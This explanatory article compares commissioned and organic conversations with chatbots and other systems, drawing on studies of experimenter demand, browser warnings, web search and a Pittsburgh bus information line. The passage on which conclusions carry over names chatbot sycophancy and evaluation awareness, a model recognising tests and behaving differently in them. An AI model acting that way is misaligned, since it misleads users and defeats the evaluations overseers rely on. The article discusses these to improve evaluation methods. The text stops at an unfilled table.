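# How paid evaluator conversations differ from organic use, and why it matters

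## Paid testers, crowdworkers and people using a chatbot for themselves

Much of what researchers know about chatbot behaviour comes from commissioned conversations, which people have because someone asked them to. For example, a company hires specialists to probe a model before release, or a university pays a few hundred strangers to chat with it for ten minutes and fill in a questionnaire. An organic conversation is one that a person starts for their own purposes. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) explained why researchers so often settle for commissioned conversations. Companies have huge numbers of real users but cannot share the data. A university that wants its own real users has to advertise for them, keep servers running around the clock and deal with ethics review and privacy, so paying people is easier. Whether the conclusions hold for everyone else depends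 on what the payment changed and on the kind of conclusion.

In an invented example, two people ask a chatbot for advice about a conflict at work. One, a woman using it for herself, writes that her manager has taken her name off a client presentation for the second time and, when she asked about it, called the change "cleaner." Her annual review with the same manager is on Thursday, and she wants to know whether to bring it up or let it go. The other is a crowdworker, someone who does small jobs for pay through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. He has been instructed to "ask for advice about a conflict at work," so he types that he has a conflict with a coworker and would like some advice. Anyone sorting chats by topic would group the two together.

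The woman's message is detailed because she is describing something that happened to her, and she will add more if the chatbot gets something wrong. If it suggests a relaxed chat with her manager, she will reply that the manager is the problem and the review is in two days. She stops when she has made up her mind or lost patience, and she may return on Thursday evening to say how it went. The crowdworker has no coworker in mind and won't act on the advice, so he accepts anything that sounds sensible. When the page shows that he has sent the required five messages, he thanks the chatbot and collects his payment.

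Eskenazi and colleagues include a transcript that shows the same slackness. In a public dataset of restaurant searches, a paid user asks for Eritrean food, the system asks whether the user wants any kind of food, and the user says yes. They contrast this with a version in which the user objects and explains what Eritrean food is like. Their point is that the worker is paid for finishing and earns nothing extra for insisting on the right restaurant or helping the system along. They wrote the second version themselves, so the comparison illustrates this point but doesn't prove it.

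A user who says "yes" to everything also deprives the researcher of evidence, because what a user does next is good evidence of whether a reply was useful. In a small study in the same paper, four raters (the authors) scored 120 system replies, once seeing only the conversation up to the reply and once seeing the user's next message as well. They agreed with one another more when they could see the next message. They scored the reply higher without it in 35.0% of cases and lower in 18.6%.

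### Who holds the conversations

Four groups of people supply most of the conversations that researchers study.

| Group | What they get for it | What they know about being observed | What ends the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers: employees or contractors with relevant skill who probe a model before release | A salary or fee for finding faults | Everything; the reading is the purpose | The fault turns up, or the time runs out |
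| Crowdworkers | Money per task or per hour | That researchers will read it, usually from a consent form | They have done what the task requires |
| Volunteers who agree to be logged | Often free access to a model | That someone will store and perhaps publish it, from a notice they accepted | They have what they came for, or give up |
| Ordinary users | Nothing; some pay for the service | That the company may keep records, if they read the terms and still remember them | They have what they came for, give up, or something interrupts |

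These groups overlap. Eskenazi and colleagues define a real user as someone who has a personal need for what the system offers and sets their own goal. By that definition, a crowdworker who finds the system useful and comes back unpaid has become a real user, and they counted such return visits that way in their own work. Volunteers who accept logging in exchange for free access are harder to classify. Their conversations are organic because they ask their own questions, but they are a self-selected group and may take their medical questions elsewhere. Expert testers differ most from ordinary users, by design, because they aren't hired to behave like the public.

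### Where the differences come from

The woman and the crowdworker differ in four ways. First, people who sign up for paid studies may be younger or have more free time than the average person with a bad manager. Second, the crowdworker is given an assigned scenario, a written situation or goal to act out. This fixes the topic and often the length of the conversation, and it means the researcher decided how many of the conversations would be about work. Third, they have different things at stake, and for the crowdworker it is the fee. Fourth, the crowdworker knows that someone is watching, which can produce an observer effect, a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that one is being studied or recorded.

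These four differences should be kept separate because they need different fixes. If researchers paid the woman to have her Tuesday conversation and told her that they would read it, she would bring the same problem and the same Thursday deadline, and any change would come from being paid and observed. If they asked crowdworkers to bring a real difficulty of their own, they would recover much of the detail and the personal stake, but the sample would still consist of crowdworkers. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) recommends starting with people who would benefit from having the tool for a particular task. Researchers collect those people's conversations with a human who plays the part of the system, train a model, and have people from the same population evaluate it. This largely addresses who takes part and what they have at stake, though the participants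 still know they are in a study. A researcher who only compares paid conversations with organic ones sees the combined effect of all four differences and cannot tell how much each contributed.

### How much people change when they know they are in a study

Psychologists worried about the effects of being watched long before chatbots. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes asking some acquaintances for a favour, and then for five push-ups. They asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. In another trial, the experimenter gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away their watches and said he would return eventually. He gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. People who were told to tear each finished sheet into at least thirty-two pieces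 still kept going for several hours. Orne acknowledged that these were informal trials with three or four people in a group.

Orne's explanation was that participants want to be good subjects, people whose behaviour helps the study succeed, so they look for signs of what the study is after. He called these signs, taken together, the study's demand characteristics. They include the recruitment notice, gossip about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. A crowdworker who has to rate how supported he feels before and after talking to a chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may supply it without deciding to. Orne thought this response was largely unconscious. He also suspected that very obvious cues have the opposite effect, because people then overcorrect in trying to be honest.

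Orne's subjects worked much harder at their additions than the restaurant searcher who settled for any kind of food, but in both cases the terms of the assignment set how hard they worked. Orne's subjects kept adding for hours because they were told to continue, while people paid per finished task work to get it finished.

Demand characteristics are often confused with two related ideas. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is observed, whatever the observer hopes to see. It is named after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago, where between 1924 and 1933 output rose among workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, whether or not they suit the researcher. In a logged study, someone might avoid mentioning their drinking even if the researchers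 had little interest in it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, make roughly these distinctions, though other writers count the Hawthorne effect among the demand characteristics.

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies that had set out to measure the effect, all but one of them in health research. Twelve found some statistically significant effect. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.17, which would move a behaviour from 50% of people to about 54%. Results varied widely between studies. Clinicians in intensive care used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse watched them covertly, and on 45% after they were told that observation was under way. The way of observing also differed between the two periods. Obstetricians who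 knew about a study of their accuracy estimated babies' weights about as well as before. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that the size depends heavily on task and context. A plausible explanation for the difference between these two cases is that people can choose to clean their hands more often but can't judge weights better just by wanting to. Talking to a chatbot is probably closer to using hand rub, since people can easily change what they mention and how polite they are.

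Economists tested demand effects on a larger scale in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019), which covers seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. The researchers told one group that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told another that they expected less. If the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than these, the answer people would give without any hints lies somewhere between the two groups' answers. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread), which is small. When the researchers said instead that participants would be doing them a favour, the gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who have to protect their approval ratings, responded no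 more strongly to these messages than a representative panel did.

Mummolo and Peterson re-ran five political science experiments on more than 12,000 people to test whether participants who knew the hypothesis would inflate the results. Telling some of them the hypothesis outright made no detectable difference. Offering a $0.25 bonus for answers that fitted the hypothesis sometimes increased the measured effect on Mechanical Turk, by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against a country developing nuclear weapons. The bonus had no effect on respondents from the survey company Qualtrics. Inattention may partly explain these results, because many respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it.

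Later work mostly agrees. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found no effect of revealing the hypothesis in three experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, and de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, judge the potential impact limited. But the effect in any particular study may be far from the average. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies and finds a modest average shift towards the hypothesis of about 0.21 standard deviations. The predicted range for a new effect runs from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it.

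These results also don't show that paid conversations resemble organic ones. Everyone in the demand experiments was already taking part in a study, and the researchers varied only how much more they told participants. Most participants chose a sum of money or ticked an answer, whereas someone chatting with a model has to decide what to write, which leaves more room for guessing what the researcher would like. Demand is also only one part of being watched, and being watched is only one of the four differences, so the woman and the crowdworker would write different messages even if neither thought about a researcher's hypothesis.

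### Which conclusions carry over

The usual name for this problem is ecological validity, the degree to which a finding from a study holds in real use. Orne used the term in much this sense and credited it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) criticised a more recent review for departing from Brunswik's original meaning. The looser sense is still useful, but it encourages a single judgement of a whole study, when the study may support several claims that hold in real use to very different degrees.

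Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. One commissioned conversation in which the model assures a user that he is right when he is plainly wrong is enough to show that it can happen, so long as the public gets the same model and could plausibly write something similar. An expert tester's unusual persistence is an advantage in finding such a case. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that sycophancy won't happen in organic use. A thousand polite crowdworker chats without a single case are little guide to what people will encounter when they use the chatbot for themselves, and even less if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

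A finding that one model is more sycophantic than another can hold even if the test conditions distort the results considerably, as long as they affect both models equally. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe a trial of posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms while public health data showed a fall, and they wondered whether the trial itself had raised both rates. If so, the rates were too high, but the comparison between the arms may still have been fair.

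In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) deliberately tried to distort comparisons between groups by asking one group, as a favour, to push its answers up and the other to push them down. Three well-known effects kept their direction among both students and online workers. The researchers could create a difference only where earlier research predicted none, and only in the larger online samples. By analogy, a comparison between two models is least trustworthy when they score nearly the same.

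How often a behaviour occurs, its prevalence, is the most fragile of these claims. Suppose conversations fall into kinds, with $w_k$ the share of conversations that are of kind $k$ and $r_k$ the rate of the behaviour within that kind. Then the prevalence is

$$p = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

and a paid study can get both the shares and the rates wrong. Say, with invented numbers, that model A flatters the user in 20% of personal disputes and 1% of homework questions, and model B in 10% and 4%. In a paid study split evenly between disputes and homework, A comes out at 10.5% and B at 7%. If real use is 5% disputes and 95% homework, A's true figure is 1.95% and B's is 4.3%. The paid study overstated A's prevalence more than fivefold, and it also put the models in the wrong order. A difference like this, between the mix of conversations studied and the mix to which the conclusion is applied, is a distribution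 shift. Had A been worse on both kinds of conversation, no change in the mix could have reversed the order.

Researchers who know the real share of each kind of conversation can correct a mismatch in shares by reweighting, which means counting some conversations more heavily than others. Differences in how often the model flatters people within each kind are harder to correct. If people with a real dispute push back, add detail and return later, the model may flatter them more or less often than it flatters a crowdworker who invented a dispute with a coworker. The crowdworker's conversations do not contain the information needed to work out which.

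## Browser warnings, passwords and web searches in the laboratory and in real use

Usability researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. To learn whether people obey security warnings or how they search the web, they usually paid people and watched them. A few studies also changed one condition at a time or compared their results with figures from real use, so they give some idea of how much each difference between paid and organic use matters.

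### Role-play and real bank accounts

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested what it takes to stop people from typing their password into a bank website that looks unsafe. They paid 67 customers of one bank, mostly students, $25 each to do small tasks on its site, such as finding the date of the last statement, while alone in a Harvard classroom. Nineteen played a doctor catching up on banking and logged in to a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions included an extra paragraph about wanting to keep the password safe. The other 28 used their own accounts.

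The researchers made the site look less safe with each errand. First they removed the padlock and the "https" that mark an encrypted connection. Next they removed the picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank tells customers to look for before they enter a password. Finally they showed a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing.

All 63 people whose actions the researchers could verify typed the password when the padlock was missing. When the picture was missing, 58 of 60 still typed it, and the two who refused were using their own accounts. Of the plain role-players, 10 of 18 (56%) continued past the full-page warning, as did 12 of the 17 (71%) whose doctor cared about security, compared with 8 of the 22 people (36%) using their own accounts.

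Role-play therefore made people look more careless than they were with their own accounts, though the evidence is weak. The researchers scored each person by how many warning signs they ignored before stopping. By that measure, the difference between the plain role-players and the own-account group could easily be chance (P = 0.184). The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled both groups of role-players (P = 0.037) or compared the security-minded doctors alone with the own-account group (P = 0.038). Oddly, the participants who had read about password safety behaved worst. That may also be chance, or, as Schechter and colleagues suggested, the longer instructions may have strengthened the sense of playing a part.

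Two of the researchers' decisions may have made the gap look smaller than it was. Three people in the own-account group said they had entered their passwords after the warning, but the software had recorded no password, so the researchers dropped them. Counting them as refusals would lower the share of that group who entered passwords from 36% to 32%. The researchers also still counted a few role-players as role-players after they forgot their role and logged in to their own accounts.

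Everyone in the experiment received the same fee, sat in the same kind of room and knew that researchers were observing, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of what people had at stake. The stakes made no difference when the padlock was missing, and all 27 people in the own-account group ignored its absence. The stakes seem to have mattered only when a warning filled the screen and people had to decide how to respond. Researchers who ask paid participants to act out medical symptoms for a chatbot have the same reason to worry, since the participants don't have the illness.

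Even the own-account group was in a study, and Schechter and colleagues listed ways in which that could have changed its behaviour. People may have been more willing to ignore these signs because a university classroom felt safe, or because they thought they had to finish to earn the $25, although they would have received it anyway. They may also have been more cautious than usual, because they guessed that the study was about security or because none of them had a bill due that day. Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, thought the first kind of influence was stronger, and that the results overestimate how often people ignore these signs in real life. He blamed a failure to understand the psychology of taking part in research. Orne's volunteers, who added up digits for hours because an experimenter had told them to, give some support to that view, but comparing groups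 within the classroom could not settle the question.

### Counting real warnings

Browsers show the warning in that experiment when they can't confirm a website's identity. Each secure site presents a certificate, a digital document used to verify who runs it. If the certificate fails the browser's check, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it warns the user and lets them decide whether to continue.

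*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied these warnings through an online survey and a laboratory experiment. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises the results. Fewer than half of the 409 people surveyed said they would continue to the site. The researchers then had 100 people in a laboratory look things up on websites that triggered a warning. On their banks' websites, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3. The percentages were slightly higher on a university library's website.

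A group at the University of British Columbia later repeated the laboratory study with a more representative sample. LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a short account of the work, describes a strong disparity between what participants did in the laboratory and what they said they would do at their own computers. The participants attributed the disparity to the security of the laboratory. People may describe their habits at home too favorably, so this alone is weak evidence that the laboratory changed their behavior.

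Akhawe and Felt could check the laboratory results against real browsing. They counted more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013, using telemetry, the usage data that a browser sends to its maker if the user has agreed. The table compares their results for certificate warnings with the laboratory figures.

| Warning | Where people met it | Share who continued |
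|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Laboratory, own bank account, 2007 | 36% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Laboratory, bank site, 2009 | 90% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Laboratory, bank site, repeat study | 72% |
| Firefox 3 | Laboratory, bank site, 2009 | 55% |
| Firefox 3.5 | Laboratory, bank site, repeat study | 80% |
| Firefox, 2013 version | Real browsing, all sites | 33.0% |
| Chrome, 2013 version | Real browsing, all sites | 70.2% |

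The Firefox rows are the fairest comparison between laboratory and field, because the warning's layout stayed the same and only its wording changed. People continued past the warning 55% to 80% of the time in the laboratory and 33.0% of the time in real browsing. Akhawe and Felt thought the new wording might explain some of the drop and the laboratory some of the rest, but they could not tell how much each contributed. As evidence of the laboratory's effect, they cited the repeat study's exit survey, in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Older Firefox warnings, which 68% to 95% of laboratory participants dismissed, looked quite different and are a poor basis for comparison.

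Chrome's rate of 70.2% is close to the laboratory results, but it partly reflects what its telemetry could count. Chrome blocked users from opening certain important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed, so the figure excludes any caution users would have shown there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between Chrome and Firefox. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In their example, someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

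Akhawe and Felt first measured a rate of 4.3% for Firefox, but this included warnings that appeared inside a small part of a page, where users may not have noticed them. Counting only warnings that filled the whole tab raised the rate to 33.0%, but left 10,976 warnings, all from people testing a pre-release version of Firefox. Studying real use let Akhawe and Felt observe realistic behaviour, but they still had to decide what to count, and the people who had agreed to share their data were not a random sample.

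The websites also differed. The laboratory figures in the table come from bank sites, while the telemetry covered every site with a certificate problem and did not identify them. If people are more careful with their bank than with a hobby forum, the real rate for banks was below Firefox's 33.0%, and the laboratory studies overestimated it by more than the table suggests.

Laboratory results also differed from one another as much as any of them differed from real use. Internet Explorer 7's warning stopped most of the participants using their own accounts in the 2007 study, but hardly anyone in the 2009 study. The 2007 participants had already seen two suspicious signs, and few had seen the warning before because Microsoft had not yet released the browser. Schechter and colleagues expected people to grow complacent once they saw it often. Sunshine and colleagues found Firefox's warning much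 more effective than Internet Explorer's, but in the repeat study slightly more people clicked through Firefox's. The repeat study took place in a second laboratory, with different participants and a slightly newer Firefox, and the ranking changed even though a comparison between two products usually holds up better across settings than a rate does.

In real browsing, people obeyed five of the six kinds of warning more often than not. They continued past 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malware sites, which infect a computer, and 9.1% of its warnings about phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords. For Chrome, the figures were 23.2% and 18.0%. Security experts had concluded from laboratory studies that users ignore warnings almost no matter what anyone does. They were wrong partly because they applied results from old warnings to newer ones, which designers had improved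 in part because of those studies.

### Comparing a person's study password with their real one

The warning studies compared different people in the laboratory and at home, so a gap between the two settings could come from who took part. Observing the same people in both settings can rule that out, but this is hard to do with passwords because researchers rarely get to see real ones. Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, noted that earlier work had often relied on passwords that people made up for a study or used for accounts of little value. They instead examined the passwords for a whole university's services.

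Fahl (2013) describes a study that directly compared the behaviour of 645 participants with their real password choices. Some took part online and others in a laboratory, with and without priming, a cue that draws attention to a subject such as security. This design let the researchers compare the usual ways of running a password study as well as ask whether such studies are realistic. Earlier researchers had tried to make password studies realistic using methods that sometimes contradict each other. Schechter and colleagues describe the same split in security research generally, where some researchers hide their interest in security and others tell participants to behave securely.

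Comparing each person's behavior in a study with their own behavior in real use can also reveal differences that an average hides. Suppose half the participants choose a weaker password than usual because the account is worthless to them, and the other half choose a stronger one because a researcher will see it. The average strength could still be right even though nobody chose a password of their usual strength. Researchers could safely use such a study to estimate the average, but not to learn what kind of person picks a weak password, because the people who picked weak passwords in the study would differ from those who do so in real use.

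### Assigned searches and self-chosen ones

In *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, Russell and Grimes compared assigned and self-chosen searches by the same people. In autumn 2005, Google and Keynote Systems paid 401 people, chosen to resemble US internet users, to do a series of web searches on their own computers over two weeks. The participants knew that software was recording them, but not that Google was involved.

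The researchers assigned most of the tasks. In one, participants had to imagine that they had just moved house and find the street address of the Stop N Shop grocery store nearest to zip code 80012. For one task in five, they wrote down something they actually wanted to find, then searched for it. The researchers dropped the news searches because behavior in them varied too much from person to person, which left 399 self-chosen sessions and 1,188 assigned ones.

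| Per session | Self-chosen | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Median time | 182 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Mean number of different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Mean number of follow-up queries sharing a word with the first | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Mean uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own searches but typed fewer queries. They repeatedly returned to the same page of results and opened more of the results on it. A researcher measuring effort by time would conclude that people try harder on their own questions, but one counting queries would conclude the opposite. Researchers therefore can't correct the data by assuming that paid participants do a little less of everything.

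Russell and Grimes offered several explanations. Assigned tasks gave people words to type and told them exactly when they had finished, while people's own goals were vaguer. One assigned task asked for a man's watch, as a gift, for less than $200, whereas one person's own goal was to "find a leather jacket." Someone with a vague goal may work out what they want by looking through the results. Interest probably mattered too, since people who don't care about a question may accept any plausible answer, much as the paid restaurant searcher did when he gave up on Eritrean food.

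Written scenarios for chatbots carry a similar risk. The crowdworker with the invented coworker copied his instructions into the chat almost word for word, so anyone studying his message to learn how people describe trouble at work would mostly learn how the researcher described it.

The size of these differences is less certain than their existence. In the assigned tasks, people searched for local information, products or images, while in their own searches they could choose anything, so the searches differed in subject as well as in how much the person cared about it. Of the three assigned types, product searches came closest to self-chosen ones in the number of distinct queries. All three still took less time on average than self-chosen searches, and the slowest type, local searches, averaged 178 seconds. The typical session had one distinct query in both conditions, and the difference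 in the average number of queries came from a minority of assigned sessions with many queries.

The self-chosen searches weren't fully organic either. Someone who has to think of a search on the spot may pick a leisurely one, such as the leather jacket, whereas someone who urgently needs a pharmacy will already have looked it up. The 287 seconds is therefore not an estimate of how long an ordinary search takes. The experiment is better evidence that choosing the task changes behaviour, even when the same people are searching for pay on their own computers with the same recording software.

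### What logs leave out

Records of real use have a serious weakness too, because they show what people did but seldom why. A person who clicks through a certificate warning may not have read it, or may know that the site belongs to their own office and that nobody has renewed the certificate. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of the people who clicked through Chrome's warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who left to do so. They took this as a sign that people who continue have given the warning less thought. But someone who visits the same faulty site every morning and already knows why the warning appears would also click quickly.

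Schechter and colleagues could ask participants why they continued past a warning, whereas telemetry would have recorded only that they continued. One participant explained that he had ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the correct picture on the bank's page. The bank had added the picture for protection, but it led him to ignore the warning, which was a stronger protection.

A study can also create situations that are rare in real use. Most people seldom encounter a forged version of their bank's website, and telemetry cannot distinguish such attacks from expired certificates. In the classroom, the researchers could show every participant the same signs of an attack in the same order, while keeping the actual connection to the bank secure. Researchers can also stage attacks on people who don't know they are in a study, but this can upset them. Schechter and colleagues describe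 an experiment in which researchers sent students phishing emails. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. Many of the students felt angry and violated when they found out.

For these reasons, neither Schechter's team nor Russell and Grimes wanted to give up artificial tasks. Schechter and colleagues thought researchers could still use role-play to compare two security features, provided that both groups acted out the same scenario. Russell and Grimes kept assigned searches for testing whether people can use a particular feature, and recommended adding self-chosen ones when the aim is to understand a whole search session. The researcher knows the right address in the grocery store task and can tell whether the person found it, but it is hard to tell whether a stranger's search for a leather jacket succeeded.

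Some researchers have tried to learn the purpose of natural behaviour by asking people to explain their own logs. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2009) labelled 700 web sessions by hand, and then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. The searchers' labels were the most accurate. Outsiders and automatic classifiers had great difficulty working out what a person was trying to do, or even where one task ended and the next began. In a similar study, He and Yilmaz recorded people's everyday searching and browsing for five days and asked them to mark which task each part belonged to. The searches in both studies were people's own, but people who expect to explain their searches to a researcher may put off some of them until the study is over.

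## A Pittsburgh bus information line with recruited callers and real callers

The browser studies couldn't fully explain the gap between laboratory and real use, partly because the warnings and websites differed as well as the people. A telephone line in Pittsburgh made for a cleaner comparison because recruited callers and the public used the same system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the system, called Let's Go, to answer spoken questions about bus times. It began as an experiment in making such systems easier for older people and non-native speakers of English to use. In autumn 2004, managers at the Port Authority of Allegheny County, which runs Pittsburgh's buses, tried it and decided it could help people who called when no operator was on duty.

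Let's Go opened to the public in March 2005. It answered calls from 7 pm to 6 am on weekdays and from 6 pm to 8 am at weekends, when callers had previously heard a recording telling them to ring back in office hours. *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) reports about 40 calls on a typical weeknight and 60 on a weekend night. The Let's Go team later let outside researchers test changes on these callers. They reasoned, in a grant summary reproduced on Grantome, that any change to a system changes what people say to it, so recordings of old calls probably can't show how a new version will do.

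The speech recogniser made many more errors with real callers than with the people in earlier tests. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number the caller said. *Let's Go Public!* (Raux, Langner and Bohus, 2005) reported a rate of 68% for the first three weeks. The same recogniser had a rate of 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers in more controlled conditions. Some real callers rang from the street, and others from rooms with a loud television or a crying baby. The rate was still 60% after the team excluded background noise and remarks that callers made to someone else.

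### Students with assigned trips and riders with their own

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, wanted to measure what a typical laboratory experiment would have got wrong. They reviewed 15 earlier experiments on spoken systems and followed the common practice. Only one of the 15 had recruited likely users through a market research company. They brought 39 students, all native speakers of American English, into a laboratory to call Let's Go from a landline. After two minutes of practice, each student made three assigned trips, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 pm. The instructions showed the trips with maps and pictures so that students would use their own words. The students were paid the same whether or not they found a bus.

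Some students asked about more than one trip in a single call. Ai and colleagues dropped those calls and compared the remaining 102 with 200 calls that the public made to the same version of Let's Go over four days.

The students used more words per turn, took more turns and spoke faster. Real callers more often interrupted the system, asked for help and used the telephone keypad. The students' calls were longer, whereas in web search people spent less time on assigned tasks than on their own. A student in a quiet room had no bus to catch and could keep answering questions until the system produced a result.

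Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006), in *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, compared usability tests of another bus timetable line with 30 months of real calls and found differences in many of the same behaviours. The widest gap was in explicit requests to quit (65% versus 3%, apparently higher in the tests). Test participants may feel they should finish properly, while someone at home can just hang up. The first real calls also differed significantly from later ones, so early organic use may not represent a system's regular users.

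Callers' interruptions led to a change in the design of Let's Go. When the system failed to understand, it used to apologise before giving help, and callers often cut in right after the apology and missed the help. Raux and colleagues removed the apology, shortened the prompts and added more specific advice, such as to speak louder. The share of failures that callers recovered from with their next utterance rose from 19.8% to 24.1%. Students who waited for the whole message might never have revealed the problem.

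The two groups also began their calls differently. Let's Go opened with "What can I do for you?", and most real callers answered with a bus route number, while the students often began with where they were leaving from or going to. Many of the real callers evidently knew which bus they wanted and needed only the time. The students had a map showing two places, and Ai and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios may have shaped the students' requests. A designer who relied on the students' calls would have prepared Let's Go for people planning a journey.

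Several measures showed no significant difference between the two groups. Callers in both groups supplied information in a similar share of their turns, and the system asked for information and confirmed it about as often with both. Ai and colleagues concluded that recordings of students might be good enough for training simulated callers that only need to choose actions such as answering or confirming, but might not be enough for training a system to cope with interruptions.

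The recogniser also rejected about as many utterances from each group, and its confidence scores were similar. But nobody had checked these automatic measures against what callers said, and Ai and colleagues warned against concluding that recognition worked equally well in both settings. In the opening turns, which they transcribed by hand, 20% of the real callers' utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the students'.

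The students completed 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and then reported a result, either a bus time or a message that it didn't cover the route. The software decided this automatically, and a call counted even if the bus was the wrong one. Raux and colleagues had earlier listened to a sample of real calls that met nearly the same definition and judged that 79% had succeeded. If that figure applied to both groups, about 64% of the students' calls and 53% of the public's succeeded. It may not have, since the students' trips were imaginary and they had little reason to object to the wrong stop.

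One of the three trips required changing buses, which Let's Go wasn't designed to handle, so easier trips would probably have raised the students' rate further. The 80.7% depends partly on which trips the researchers chose, and another laboratory could have gotten a quite different figure from the same students.

### A competition that gave different winners

The students and the public used the same system, so the experiment could show that a rate changed but not whether a comparison between systems would give the same result with both groups. In 2010 the Let's Go team ran a competition in which research groups built their own systems for the same job. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes two rounds of testing, called the control test and the live test.

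Most callers in the control test were researchers who worked on spoken dialogue systems, and most did not know Pittsburgh. A web page gave each caller eight scenarios, and they rang each of four systems twice. In one scenario, the caller needed to get from a street corner near Carnegie Mellon to the airport on route 28X by 10:45 am. The organisers dropped one system, which had connection problems and completed few calls. The other three then answered the public line in two-day turns in July and August 2010, for 14 days each.

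This time people judged success by hand. A system succeeded if it gave a correct bus time or correctly told the caller that no such bus existed. The judges accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk and a time within an hour of the one requested. The success rates below leave out live calls in which the caller never spoke. Black and colleagues called the systems SYS1, SYS3 and SYS4, but figures the teams published separately show which system each label refers to.

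| System | Success, control test (standard error) | Success, live test (standard error) | Word error rate, control | Word error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1, the original Let's Go | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3, from Cambridge University | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4, from AT&T | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | 27.5% | 35.7% |

SYS3 led SYS4 by 14.8 points in the control test and trailed it by 7.3 points with real callers. The standard error indicates how far a percentage would typically stray by chance, given the number of calls. To get the standard error of a difference between two independent percentages, one squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root:

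$$\text{control: } \frac{89.4-74.6}{\sqrt{3.6^2+4.8^2}}=\frac{14.8}{6.0}\approx 2.5 \qquad \text{live: } \frac{71.9-64.6}{\sqrt{1.7^2+2.3^2}}=\frac{7.3}{2.9}\approx 2.5$$

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 2.5 standard errors, so a researcher could reasonably have named a winner from either test alone. SYS3 fell by 24.8 points, nearly six standard errors. SYS4 fell by 2.7 points and SYS1 by 4.6, both less than one standard error.

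These calculations treat every call as independent, but each person in the control test called each system twice, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat different. SYS4's lead in the live test also depends on leaving out silent calls, which made up 9.7% of its calls and 4.7% of SYS3's. If silent calls counted as failures, SYS4 would score about 65% and SYS3 about 62%, a lead only slightly larger than one standard error. SYS3's large advantage in the control test would still have disappeared in the live test.

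Thomson, Yu and colleagues reported in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge* that their system, SYS3, beat the original Let's Go by 24.5 points in the control test. With the public, it led by 4.3 points, about 1.4 standard errors. The control test's conditions had helped SYS3 far more than the original, so comparing the two systems did not cancel out the effect of those conditions.

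### How the calls failed

Black and colleagues also recorded what each system told its callers and how often that information was correct. We can use these figures to calculate how often calls failed in each way, as a share of all calls in which the caller spoke.

| System and test | No answer given | Wrongly said there was no bus | Gave a wrong bus time |
|---|---|---|---|
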